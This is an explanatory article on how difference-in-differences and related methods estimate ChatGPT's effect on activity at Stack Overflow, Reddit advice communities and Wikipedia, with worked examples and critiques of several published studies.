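# Difference-in-differences studies of how a generative AI release changes the use of online content

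## How a difference-in-differences study of a chatbot launch works

Difference-in-differences is a statistical method for estimating the effect of an event when researchers could not run an experiment. The researcher takes one group that the event should have affected and another it should have affected less, measures how much each changed over the same dates, and subtracts the second change from the first. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace the method to the 1840s and call it the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. Since 2023 researchers have applied it to ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, to find out whether people who can ask a chatbot read, edit or post less on sites such as Wikipedia, the programming forum Stack Overflow and the discussion site Reddit.

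del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, estimated that ChatGPT cut weekly posts on Stack Overflow by about 16%. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, found no decline in Reddit's advice communities, and their results rule out any fall larger than 3.4%. Both findings could be right because the sites are different, but Ibrahim and Zaki argue that the choice of comparison alone can produce disagreements of this size.

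### The number nobody can observe

The effect of ChatGPT's release on the number of Stack Overflow posts in March 2023 is the actual count minus the count there would have been if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The second count can't be observed, so every study has to estimate it.

The count from before the release can stand in for what would have happened without it only if nothing else would have changed the count in the meantime, and on these sites much else was changing. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that Stack Overflow's weekly posts fell by about 7,000 a year, from roughly 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. A researcher who simply compared 2022 with 2023 would attribute another year of that decline to ChatGPT. News and holidays also affect activity. The Chinese New Year and the start of the Russian invasion of Ukraine are both visible in the study's forum data.

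Seasons are a subtler problem because they affect different kinds of content differently. Ibrahim and Zaki found that Reddit's emotional-support communities run nearly 5% below their annual average from December to May, while its informational communities stay within 1% of theirs. ChatGPT launched just before December, so comparing the months before and after the launch would show a gap of about 4% between the two kinds of community that has nothing to do with AI. Ibrahim and Zaki avoid this by comparing the December-to-May period after the launch with the same six months a year earlier. A long decline or a big news year would still distort a simple before-and-after comparison.

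### Four averages and two subtractions

A second group of content can help with the rest. Suppose a researcher collects two sets of encyclopedia articles. The treated group is the content that the researcher expects the release to affect more, in this case articles that ChatGPT can reproduce well. The comparison group is articles that it reproduces badly. The numbers below are invented.

| Average monthly views per article | Treated group | Comparison group | Gap |
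|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| After the release | 850 | 550 | 300 |
| Change | −150 | −50 | −100 |

The comparison group lost 50 views. If the treated group would also have lost 50 without ChatGPT, its articles would have had 950 views each. They had 850, so the estimated effect is −100 views per article per month.

A before-and-after comparison of the treated group would overstate the effect of ChatGPT, because the fall of 150 views includes 50 that the articles would have lost anyway. Comparing the two groups only after the release would also be misleading. The articles ChatGPT can reproduce had 850 views against 550 for the others because they were more popular all along, not because ChatGPT brought them readers. Subtracting the comparison group's change from the treated group's change removes both errors. This calculation assumes that both groups would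 have lost the same number of views without ChatGPT. A researcher who expected equal percentage falls instead would get a different estimate from the same table.

### The same calculation as a regression

Real data cover many articles, communities or sites (the "units") over many weeks or months. Researchers usually handle them with a regression of this form:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \phi_t + \beta\,(\text{Treated}_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

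Here $Y_{it}$ is the outcome for unit $i$ on date $t$, such as the views of one article in one month. The unit fixed effect $\alpha_i$ is a constant for each article that absorbs lasting differences between articles, such as more people looking up France than a village in France. The date fixed effect $\phi_t$ is a constant for each month that absorbs changes shared by all the articles, such as a holiday lull. The product $\text{Treated}_i \times \text{Post}_t$ equals one for treated articles after the release and zero otherwise. Its coefficient $\beta$ is the difference-in-differences estimate, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the part of the outcome that the other terms don't explain.

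With two periods and the same units in both, $\beta$ equals the result of the two subtractions, as Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) explain in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*. In the example, it would be −100. With many months of data on the same units, $\beta$ compares the average of all months after the release with the average of all months before.

The regression also yields a standard error, which measures how much the estimate could vary by chance. Researchers normally compute it in a way that allows errors within a unit to be correlated over time, because a community that is unusually busy one month tends to be busy the next. Treating 12 months of data from one community as 12 independent observations would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

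Fixed effects remove whatever is constant about a unit and whatever is common to all units on a given date, but they don't remove changes over time that affect only one group. For this reason, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add a separate straight-line trend for each site, so that a steady earlier decline on Stack Overflow does not count as an effect of ChatGPT. This adds the assumption that each site would have stayed on its trend line without ChatGPT.

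### What the estimate assumes

The quantity that these studies aim at is the average effect on the treated group. Write $Y_i(1)$ for an article's views after the release and $Y_i(0)$ for the views it would have had at the same date without the release. The target is then

$$E[\,Y_i(1) - Y_i(0) \mid \text{Treated}_i = 1\,],$$

the average of that difference over treated articles. It is not an effect on Wikipedia as a whole, since the comparison articles do not enter the average. The subtraction recovers it only under three assumptions, which *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) sets out together.

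Parallel trends is the assumption that, without the release, both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at very different levels. If the treated articles in the example would have lost 120 views anyway, the true effect would be −30, and the other 70 views of the estimated −100 would come from the difference in trends. Baker and colleagues stress that nothing in the design guarantees parallel trends. In a randomised trial, chance makes the groups comparable, but here a researcher has sorted content by a property that may be correlated with its topic, age or popularity. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because it concerns what would have happened without ChatGPT.

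The next assumption is that nobody responded before the release. If readers had changed their habits in advance, the "before" average would already contain part of the effect. This assumption is fairly safe for ChatGPT. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), the launch was so quiet that many OpenAI employees missed it, and the highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. ChatGPT had a million within five days. However, people were already using other AI tools before the release. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) refers to lessons from earlier models already in use, GPT-3 and the programming model Codex. The studies therefore measure what ChatGPT added to the tools people already had.

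Finally, the release must not change the comparison group's activity, a condition known as no spillovers. For a chatbot, this is the least plausible of the three conditions.

### Reading an event-study plot

With monthly data a researcher can repeat the double subtraction for every month, and an event-study plot is a chart of the results. Time runs along the horizontal axis, with a vertical line at the release. One period, usually the last before the release, serves as the reference, and each point shows how much the gap between the groups has changed since then:

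$$\hat\beta_t = (\bar Y_{\text{treated},t} - \bar Y_{\text{treated},\text{ref}}) - (\bar Y_{\text{comparison},t} - \bar Y_{\text{comparison},\text{ref}})$$

Suppose the gap was 400 views in November 2022, the reference month. Each month's point is its gap minus 400, so a gap of 405 in August 2022 gives +5, and gaps of 370 in January 2023 and 300 in April 2023 give −30 and −100.

The true effect is zero to the left of the line, so those points show how the groups were moving relative to each other before ChatGPT existed. Ideally, they are scattered closely around zero. If the points slope steadily down towards the release and continue at the same angle afterwards, they suggest a pre-trend, meaning a gap that was already changing, rather than an effect of the release. The points to the right of the line show the estimated effect over time. The vertical bars show the statistical uncertainty,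 and wide bars on the left mean there could be a sizeable pre-trend even if the plot looks flat.

Two features of the chart are easy to misread. The reference point is zero by construction, so it provides no evidence, and an unusual reference month shifts every other point up or down. The further right a point lies, the longer the two groups would have had to stay on parallel paths without the launch for it to be correct. Baker and colleagues therefore conclude that estimating long-run effects requires stronger assumptions than estimating short-run ones.

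In their plot for Stack Overflow, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues set the week before the release to zero and estimate a separate point for each of the 100 weeks before the release and the 25 weeks after it. The estimate begins to fall steadily about eight weeks after the launch and levels off at a decline of around 25% by the end of April 2023, well beyond the 16% average. One would expect a slow decline if programmers took up the chatbot gradually, but the plot alone can't rule out that Stack Overflow began to diverge from the other sites early in 2023 for some other reason.

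### Why a chatbot launch is an awkward event

The method suits events that affect some units but not others. Baker and colleagues use the example of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, which many states expanded in 2014 and others did not. The states that declined show what happened without the expansion. ChatGPT's launch left almost no comparison group of this kind, because OpenAI made it available free and nearly everywhere on one day. It was officially unavailable in Russia and China, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that people there reached it through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

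Xu, Zhao and Ding (2024), in *Factorial Difference-in-Differences*, show that when an event reaches every unit, the calculation gives the effect on one group minus the effect on the other, assuming parallel trends and no early response. This difference equals the effect on the treated group only if the event left the comparison group's average outcome unchanged. Shahn (2023), in *Subgroup Difference in Differences to Identify Effect Modification Without a Control Group*, reaches the same result using the example of a policy that applies to both men and women. Comparing the two groups identifies how much the policy's effects on them differ, even if neither effect is known.

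Suppose ChatGPT caused 30 of the 50 views that the comparison articles lost in the invented example. Both groups would then have lost 20 views without the release, so the true effect on the treated articles is −130 views. The study's estimate is −130 minus −30, or −100, which understates the loss. If ChatGPT had instead sent extra readers to the comparison articles, the study would overstate the loss. An estimate of zero could mean that neither group lost views to ChatGPT or that both lost the same number. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) accept that if the release also affected their comparison articles, their estimate captures only the additional effect on the articles that ChatGPT reproduces well, not the full effect.

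Xu and colleagues also warn that when an outcome changes more in one group than in another, the trait that defines the groups may not be the cause. In their main example, Chinese counties with more social capital saw a smaller rise in deaths during the famine of 1958–1961. This does not establish that social capital saved lives, since those counties may also have been richer or better governed. Similarly, articles that ChatGPT reproduces well might lose more readers just because they are the ones people consult for a quick fact. To claim that the resemblance caused the loss, a researcher has to rule out other differences between the groups that could have affected how their readership changed.

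The other difficulty is that people adopted ChatGPT gradually, over years. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT*, estimate that around 10% of the world's adults were using it by July 2025, and Ibrahim and Zaki cite a survey in which nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI within two years of the launch. Researchers can't tell from page and post counts which readers used a chatbot, so the studies estimate the effect of a chatbot being available rather than of using one. If a tenth of a site's readers use a chatbot and each of them halves their visits, the site loses 5% of its traffic; if four-tenths do, it loses 20%. A small estimate from early 2023 is therefore weak evidence that chatbots are poor substitutes. Dividing the estimate by a national adoption rate would not solve the problem, since programmers on Stack Overflow are unlikely to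 have adopted chatbots at the national rate. Waiting longer brings more users into the data but also more unrelated events, which is why Ibrahim and Zaki report one window covering the first six months and another covering 2024–25.

### What the studies count, and against what

"Use" of a site can mean page views, search referrals, edits or posts. Page views measure reading. Search referrals are visits that arrive through a link on a search engine, and they can fall either because people ask a chatbot instead of searching or because the search engine displays its own AI answer, as Google has done with AI Overviews since May 2024. Edits are changes to existing pages, made by volunteers whose motives differ from those of readers, and Lyu and colleagues find much clearer evidence of a relative fall in views than in edits. Posts are new questions and answers on a forum. Their number can hold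 steady while chatbots write a growing share of them, so Ibrahim and Zaki used software that detects AI-written text to check for this. A fall in questions posted also means fewer public answers for later readers, whereas a fall in views leaves existing pages available.

Researchers have chosen a comparison in four ways. Some compare the affected site with other sites or with its own record a year earlier. Others stay within one site and compare articles that a chatbot can reproduce with articles that it cannot. Some narrow that comparison to recently created articles and count only activity in each article's first months. Others compare places or people that gained access to AI at different times, such as countries where OpenAI offered ChatGPT and countries where it did not.

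## Comparing the affected site with other sites or with its own past

A comparison between whole sites can capture losses that a comparison within one site would miss. Suppose a researcher studies easy questions on Stack Overflow, which ChatGPT answers well, and uses hard ones, which it doesn't, as the comparison group. When people take the easy questions to ChatGPT, fewer programmers visit the site, and the experts who answer there for recognition have a smaller audience. If those experts answer fewer hard questions as a result, activity in the comparison group also falls, and the researcher underestimates the damage. Someone who compares Stack Overflow's total activity with that of other sites counts both losses.

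Losses on Stack Overflow seem to have spread beyond simple questions. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, the journal version of their 2023 preprint, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated the fall separately for users with different amounts of experience. Posting fell by about 22% relative to other sites among users with 1 to 10 earlier posts and among those with 11 to 100. It fell by 15% among users with more than 100, and by only 8% among first-time posters, who tend to ask the most basic questions. Among the experienced users the fall was steeper for answers, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest may reflect the smaller audience. A study comparing simple questions with harder ones would have included some of this loss in its comparison group.

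The drawback is that a researcher has to find other sites that would have followed the same path, and there are very few candidates.

### Stack Overflow against four other forums

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose four. Two cover the same subject as Stack Overflow in places where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT: the Russian-language version of Stack Overflow, and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming forum. The other two are Mathematics, for university-level questions, and Math Overflow, for research-level ones. Their users could open ChatGPT as easily as anyone else, but it was little help to them. The free version scored no higher than the 20th percentile on advanced high-school mathematics exams.

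The two pairs guard against different errors. If programmers everywhere had started asking fewer questions in early 2023, the Russian and Chinese forums should have declined too. If a change had affected the English-language question-and-answer sites that share Stack Overflow's software, it should have appeared on the mathematics sites. The result holds when del Rio-Chanona and colleagues leave out the Russian and Chinese forums. This check matters because the war in Ukraine also affected the Russian forum.

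In the 2023 preprint, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues fitted this regression to weekly counts of questions and answers:

$$\text{IHS}(\text{Posts}_{pt}) = \alpha_p + \lambda_t + \theta_p t + \beta\,\text{Treated}_{pt} + \varepsilon_{pt}$$

Here $\alpha_p$ and $\lambda_t$ are the platform and week fixed effects, and $\theta_p t$ is each platform's straight-line trend. $\text{Treated}_{pt}$ equals one for Stack Overflow from the week of the release onwards. IHS, the inverse hyperbolic sine, behaves like a logarithm for large counts but is also defined at zero. The data cover five platforms over 230 weeks, from January 2019 to the end of May 2023, for a total of 1,150 platform-weeks. The estimate of $\beta$ was −0.170, which means an average fall of $1 - e^{-0.170}$, or 15.6%.

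The journal version changes the main model, which now uses ordinary logarithms, has no platform trends, and covers only 370 platform-weeks, starting in January 2022. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues shortened the period to exclude the surge in posting during the pandemic in 2020 and the return to trend in 2021. They moved the platform trends and the longer period to robustness checks. The new coefficient is −0.163, a 15% fall in posting. The estimate barely changed, which is reassuring because a straight line fitted through the pandemic could easily have distorted the first one.

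The preprint's abstract gives a fall of 16%, and the journal's gives 25%. The figures differ because the journal's is the fall reached by the end of April 2023, not the six-month average. For questions alone, the average fall in the journal version is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero.

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call the 25% a lower bound, because the four comparison forums probably lost some posts to ChatGPT too. That reasoning is right as far as it goes, but it depends on parallel trends. If Stack Overflow would have declined faster than the other four without ChatGPT, the estimate could be too large in spite of the spillovers.

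Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also chose not to extend the comparison past May 2023, because people in Russia and China gained access to other good models and the models got much better at mathematics. Most of Stack Overflow's decline came later. Weekly posts fell from 60,000 in May 2022 to 30,000 in May 2024, and Tangermann reports in *Stack Underflow* that monthly questions fell from over 21,000 in January 2025 to 3,607 in December. These are raw counts, and no unaffected programming forum remains to show how much of the fall is due to AI.

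### Inference with one treated site

The published estimate has a standard error of 0.058, so it looks clearly different from zero. That standard error accounts for shocks that hit all five sites in the same month, but it is calculated as if each month were independent of the next. The greater danger is a slow change that affects only Stack Overflow and lasts half a year, such as a shift in how moderators treat new questions. With only one treated site, the calculation cannot distinguish such a change from the effect of ChatGPT.

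With only five sites, a permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.2, so it can't meet the usual 0.05 threshold. The researcher treats each site in turn, including unaffected ones such as Russian Stack Overflow, as if it were the affected site and estimates its "effect" against the other four. If the release had no effect and all five sites were equally likely to diverge, Stack Overflow itself would have a one-in-five chance of showing the largest change, so the p-value would be 0.2 even if it had lost 90% of its posts.

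This doesn't make the effect doubtful, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, mainly from how far Stack Overflow diverged from the other sites over comparable periods before the launch. The journal version's main period includes only 48 weeks before the release, too few for two separate periods as long as the 25 weeks after it.

With so few comparison sites, each one also strongly affects the estimate. In the journal version's regression, the estimate equals the change in the logarithm of Stack Overflow's posts minus the unweighted average of the same change on the other four sites. Segmentfault makes up a quarter of that average, although it has received roughly 300,000 posts since it began, about as many as Stack Overflow received in five weeks of 2022. If posting on Segmentfault had risen by 20% for some local reason, a true fall of 11% on Stack Overflow would have appeared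 as a fall of 15%.

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues looked for support in a different kind of data, a survey of 89,184 developers that Stack Overflow ran in May 2023. Respondents who used ChatGPT were 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute every week than non-users of similar age, experience and job, a relative difference of 2.7%. The direction fits, but the difference is far smaller than 15%. One likely reason is that Stack Overflow recruited respondents mainly through its own channels, so people who had already left for ChatGPT were unlikely to answer. The survey also can't show whether ChatGPT caused the difference.

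### Letting the data choose the comparison sites

Synthetic control builds a comparison from many sites instead of a few picked by judgement. The researcher looks for a weighted combination of other sites whose traffic closely tracked the affected site's traffic before the event. The researcher then applies the same weights to those sites' traffic after the event to predict what the affected site would have received without it. The estimated effect is the actual traffic minus the prediction.

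Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, used a version of this method on daily visits to the 1,000 most popular websites from September 2022 to March 2023. They chose the weights with LASSO, a regression technique that minimises

$$\sum_{t<T_0}\Big(Y_t - w_0 - \sum_j w_j X_{jt}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

where $Y_t$ is Stack Overflow's traffic on day $t$, $X_{jt}$ is the traffic of site $j$, $w_0$ is a constant, and $T_0$ is the release date. The second term penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. It is essential here, because there were about 90 days before the launch and 1,000 candidate sites. Without a penalty, some combination would match those 90 days perfectly by coincidence and predict nothing.

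Burtch and colleagues estimate that Stack Overflow lost about 1 million visitors a day, equal to 12% of its traffic just before the release. A large pool of sites helps with the inference problem because a researcher can run the same procedure on each of the other sites and count how many show a gap as large as Stack Overflow's. The smallest possible p-value is then about 0.001 rather than 0.2.

The procedure selects the weights to produce a close match before the launch, so that match is weaker evidence than it looks in a chart. The fitting period also covers only the autumn. A combination of sites that tracks Stack Overflow through ordinary working weeks may not track it through Christmas, when many programmers are off work but people are still shopping online. ChatGPT may also have changed the number of visitors to some of the popular sites.

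### The same topics a year earlier

To measure the change in the number of questions, Burtch and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with its own past. They counted questions on each of the site's 50 most popular topics, such as Python and SQL, from October 2022 to mid-March 2023. The comparison group is the same 50 topics over the same months a year earlier, with 30 November 2021 as a pretend launch date.

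An invented example shows what the subtraction does.

| Weekly questions on one topic | Autumn | Winter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 (comparison) | 1,000 | 960 | −40 |
| 2022–23 (treated) | 880 | 700 | −180 |

The estimated effect is −180 minus −40, or −140 questions a week. The usual winter dip cancels out because it occurs in both years. Comparing only the two winters would give −260, but 120 of that weekly decline had already occurred by the autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

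Ibrahim and Zaki object that year-earlier comparisons leave any long-running trend in the estimate. That is correct for a comparison of two winters. When the comparison uses the autumn and winter averages from both years, a steady decline also cancels, because it lowers the winter figure relative to the autumn one by the same amount each year. The estimate still includes any change in the rate of decline, so if Stack Overflow was already losing users faster in late 2022 than in late 2021, the extra loss is counted as an effect of ChatGPT. This is a serious possibility for a site that had been shrinking for six years.

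The comparison year must also have been ordinary. *The Consequences of Generative AI for UGC and Online Community Engagement*, an earlier version by Burtch, Lee and Chen, states this assumption as "seasonally stable" patterns, meaning that one year differs from the next only in its overall level. But the comparison year begins in October 2021, within the period that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues excluded because posting was still falling from its pandemic peak. If that decline continued into the winter, the comparison year contains an unusually large fall and the estimate of ChatGPT's effect is too small. Burtch and colleagues found no significant differences between the two years in the months before the launch date, but they could compare only October and November.

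In that earlier version, Burtch and colleagues estimated that questions fell by about 18% over four months. They found no decline when they applied the same method to Reddit communities on matching programming topics. This contrast is evidence against explanations such as an unusual Christmas or a hiring slump that left programmers with fewer problems to ask about, since either should have reduced questions on both sites. The comparison is limited because many of the 50 topics have no clear equivalent on Reddit, and some programmers may have moved from one site to the other.

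Burtch and colleagues attribute the contrast to social ties, arguing that people go to Reddit for company as well as answers and that a chatbot is a poor substitute for company. Their data can't establish this, because the two sites differ in other ways, including how strictly moderators treat questions.

The two research teams disagree about who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of the accounts asking questions rose after the launch, and concluded that newer users were the most likely to leave. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found the smallest fall among first-time posters. They note this conflict but do not resolve it. Part of it may arise because the teams measured experience differently, one by account age and the other by number of earlier posts.

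### Advice communities on Reddit

Gao and Hahn (2025), in *The Impact of ChatGPT on People's Engagement with Online Advice Communities*, studied communities where people ask about relationships, careers and health. According to Ibrahim and Zaki, Gao and Hahn compared 17 Reddit communities with the same communities a year earlier and found that posts fell by 0.227 per 10,000 members per day. Ibrahim and Zaki convert this to 8.3% of the average, which was 2.742.

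A rate per member can fall because a community gains members who never post. If the number of posts stayed the same, a 9% rise in membership would be enough to lower the rate by 8.3%. A year-on-year comparison doesn't remove long-run changes such as membership growth. The study is also an early result, since Gao and Hahn describe a second analysis and a laboratory experiment as still planned. Ibrahim and Zaki dispute the finding, for reasons discussed in a later section.

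Some researchers compare a community only with its own past. In an interrupted time series, they fit a line to the months before an event, extend it, and check whether activity jumps or changes slope when the event happens. Koonchanok used this method in *Do Students Still Ask Each Other?* to study Reddit communities about the SAT, an American university admissions test. Requests for explanations from other students showed no immediate decline after the launch. The method removes a steady trend, but it can't separate the launch's effect from the effects of anything else that happened around December 2022. It is also better at detecting a sudden drop than the gradual one that slow adoption would produce.

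### How far the Stack Overflow estimates agree

Xue, Wang and colleagues, who compared content within Stack Overflow, made the largest revision to their estimate. In *ChatGPT Is A User-Generated Knowledge-Sharing Killer* (2023), they estimated that the launch reduced questions by 2.6% on average. In the journal version, *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* (2026), the average reduction for the same site, outcome and event is 14.09%, more than five times as large, rising to 27.88% by May 2023. Some of the difference could come from a longer period after the launch, because the effect grew over time, or from a different comparison group. The researchers had already cited evidence of parallel trends in 2023, so that evidence did not guarantee a stable estimate.

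| Study | What it counts | Average fall | Fall by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, journal version | Questions and answers | 15% | About 25% |
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, journal version | Questions only | 10% | |
| Burtch and colleagues, early version | Questions on 50 topics | 18% | |
| Burtch and colleagues, journal version | Daily visitors | 12% | |
| Xue and colleagues | Questions | 2.6% | |
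| *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* | Questions | 14% | 28% |

Apart from the 2.6%, the averages lie between 10% and 18%, even though the researchers used other forums, popular websites, earlier years and other content on the same site as comparisons. These designs have different weaknesses, so the agreement between them is stronger evidence than any one standard error. But if Stack Overflow's decline sped up in early 2023 for a reason other than ChatGPT, the researchers who compared it with other sites or with its own past would all have counted the extra loss as an effect of ChatGPT.

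### Twelve editions of Wikipedia

Wikipedia has more units to compare, because each language edition has its own readers and editors. Reeves, Yin and Simperl's *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared six editions whose readers mostly had access to ChatGPT (Arabic, English, Italian, Swahili, Swedish and Urdu) with six whose readers mostly lived where OpenAI did not offer it (Amharic, Farsi, Russian, Tigrinya, Uzbek and Vietnamese). It examined page views, visiting devices, edits and editors.

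They began with Wilcoxon tests, which compare the ranks of values before and after an event, so a few days of extreme traffic have little effect on the result. Page views were significantly lower after the launch only in the Swedish edition. Edits fell significantly in four editions, but three of those were Farsi, Russian and Vietnamese, whose readers had no official access to ChatGPT.

These tests do little to account for seasonal changes, so Reeves and colleagues also ran a panel regression on data from January 2021 to January 2024. For each language, it estimates how much activity changed after the launch, controlling for the day of the week, the week of the year and the passage of time. Page views rose in five of the six editions with access to ChatGPT, by 7.5% in English to 18.3% in Arabic, and fell by 8.5% in Swahili. They also rose in five of the six editions without access, by up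 to 30.3% in Farsi. Most of the estimates for edits were not statistically significant. Reeves and colleagues conclude that use did not drop significantly, but that ChatGPT may have slowed the growth in readership where it was available.

Tilman Bayer reviewed the study in *ChatGPT did not kill Wikipedia, but might have reduced its growth*, published in the *Signpost*, a newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers produce. He calls the first set of tests "fairly crude" and criticises the lack of published data and code. Without them, nobody can check whether the page views include automated visits, which Wikipedia's data service counts by default. He also objects that the regression has no term for long-term trends. This criticism doesn't apply to the preprint, whose formula includes an effect of time in days.

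Bayer cites a better precedent. In 2019, researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, forecast the page views the site would have had without a new feature that let readers preview an article without opening it. The difference between forecast and actual views was consistent with the result of a randomised experiment. A site's own past can therefore provide a good comparison, at least for a change that reaches readers all at once. The comparison is harder to make for ChatGPT because readers took it up gradually.

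Bayer also notes that Reeves and colleagues never subtract one group's change from the other's. A rough version can be calculated from their published coefficients. Page views rose by an average of 0.078 log points in the six editions with access to ChatGPT and 0.140 in the six without, a difference of −0.062, or a relative loss of about 6%. The changes vary so much between languages that the standard error is about 0.057, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 17% to a gain of 7%. Without Swahili, whose traffic is small and erratic, the estimated loss shrinks to 3%. Twelve editions are too few, and too different from one another, to show whether Wikipedia lost readers to ChatGPT.

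## Comparing articles a chatbot can reproduce with articles it cannot

A researcher can compare thousands of articles within English Wikipedia alone. They run on the same software and depend on the same search engines for readers. If Google starts ranking Wikipedia lower, or the site changes its design, the effect on both groups of articles is similar and mostly cancels out. In a comparison between Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, such a change could affect only one site and would not cancel out.

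Splitting a site's articles into groups can also reveal losses that are hard to see in its total views. Suppose the articles a chatbot can replace account for a fifth of a site's views and lose 15% of those views. The total falls by only 3%, far too little to detect by comparing twelve language editions. Lyu and colleagues object that site-wide totals, such as those Reeves and colleagues studied, combine readers who want a quick fact, which a chatbot can supply, with readers who want to study a subject in depth. They therefore sorted articles by how closely ChatGPT could imitate them.

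### From a title to a label

Lyu and colleagues began with the 1,000 most-viewed English Wikipedia pages in each month from July 2015 to November 2023. Many pages appear in several months, so the pool contains 20,775 different articles. They chose popular pages because random fluctuations matter less when counts are large. The comparison uses only the 2,206 articles created since January 2020, because it counts activity only while an article is fairly new.

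Lyu and colleagues then gave the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo only the title of each article and asked it to write a Wikipedia-style article. They chose this model because most ChatGPT users had access to it in 2023, although its training data ended in September 2021.

To compare the two texts for each title, they used an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Theirs was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The similarity score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, $A$ and $B$:

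$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{\sum_k A_k B_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k A_k^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_k B_k^2}}$$

Suppose each list had only two numbers and the Wikipedia article's list were (3, 4). If the chatbot article's list were (4, 3), the score would be (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5), or 0.96. If it were (5, 0), the score would be 15/25, or 0.60. The score depends only on the proportions between the numbers in each list, so doubling every number in one list would not change it.

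Lyu and colleagues call articles with scores above the median "similar" and use them as the treated group. The rest are "dissimilar" and form the comparison group. The researchers recalculate the median each time they change the maximum article age, so an article with a score near the median can be similar in one regression and dissimilar in another.

The pool extends a year past ChatGPT's launch, and an article created in 2023 enters only if it reached the top 1,000 in some month of that year. If ChatGPT kept some replaceable articles out of the top 1,000, they are missing from the data, and the study may understate the loss. Every article in the sample was among the most popular on Wikipedia at least once, so the study leaves out the "long tail of niche topics" that Hannah Li, one of the researchers, worries about in Columbia Business School's account of the work.

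### What a high score means

Lyu and colleagues treat the score as a proxy for both how well ChatGPT could replace the article for a user and how well GPT-3.5 has mastered the topic. Bayer, reviewing the study in The Signpost (2025), writes that they do so "somewhat speculatively".

There is a reasonable case for grouping articles by this score, since a model that has no information about a subject can neither reproduce the article nor teach a reader about the subject. GPT-3.5, for example, would have to invent the plot and reviews of a film released in 2022, which should lower the score. The score is also based on the chatbot's actual output, and the same rule applies to every article, so researchers can't assign individual articles to groups with the results in mind.

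Two texts can be similar without agreeing on the facts. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested a small embedding model on 8,327 short texts, each with two variants. One variant was a near-copy with a single fact changed, such as "beryllium" for "magnesium". The other was a rewrite in different words that kept all the facts. The model rated the false near-copy as closer to the original than the rewrite in 99.58% of cases. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which explains part of this result, but the false copies still scored higher on average when compared with the rewrites that added the least length.

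The embedding model that Lyu and colleagues used has a similar weakness with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested it on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", Alice had a 20% stake in one answer and a 5% stake in the other. The model placed the correct answer closer to the question 52.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that 19 of 24 embedding models compare numbers more by how they look than by how large they are. These tests use short texts, and an article full of errors would probably differ from Wikipedia's in other ways too. Still, a chatbot could get an article's dates and population figures wrong with very little effect on the similarity score.

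This is a serious problem for the claim about mastery. It matters less for the claim about substitution, because readers may not notice the errors, and someone who accepts a wrong answer has no more reason to open Wikipedia than someone who gets a right one. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked users to compare ChatGPT's answers with accepted human answers to the same questions. According to Liu's summary in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026), ChatGPT's answers were often wrong, but users still preferred them about a third of the time, usually for their style.

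The opposite error seems more damaging to me as a measure of substitution: a chatbot can satisfy a reader without reproducing the article.

Most people who look up a country want its capital or population, not a long history. Lyu and colleagues note that most Wikipedia readers have shallow needs like this. A chatbot can meet them in one line, even if GPT-3.5's full article is very different from Wikipedia's. The similarity score therefore measures how closely GPT-3.5 can reproduce an encyclopedia article, which few people ask a chatbot to write.

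### What else the score may track

Even if the score does reflect substitutability, it may also reflect properties of articles, such as the date of the subject, that affect readership for other reasons. GPT-3.5 had no data on events after September 2021, so articles about later events probably fall disproportionately into the dissimilar group. Readership of such articles rises while the event is in the news and then falls, whether or not readers have a chatbot.

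Similar and dissimilar articles may also cover different subjects, which could bias the estimate. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Wikipedia's articles were less like those in Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia Elon Musk launched in October 2025, for elected officials and controversial topics than for other subjects. Grokipedia copies much of its content from Wikipedia, so this pattern may not hold for GPT-3.5. If it does, the US midterm elections of November 2022 would have raised readership in the dissimilar group just before the launch. The drop in that group's readership after the elections would then have hidden some of the loss among similar articles. Other subjects could bias the estimate in the opposite direction. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found a slight decline in views of some scientific categories in the second half of 2024, which shows that readership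 trends can differ by subject. Comparing similar and dissimilar articles within the same subject would remove some of this bias.

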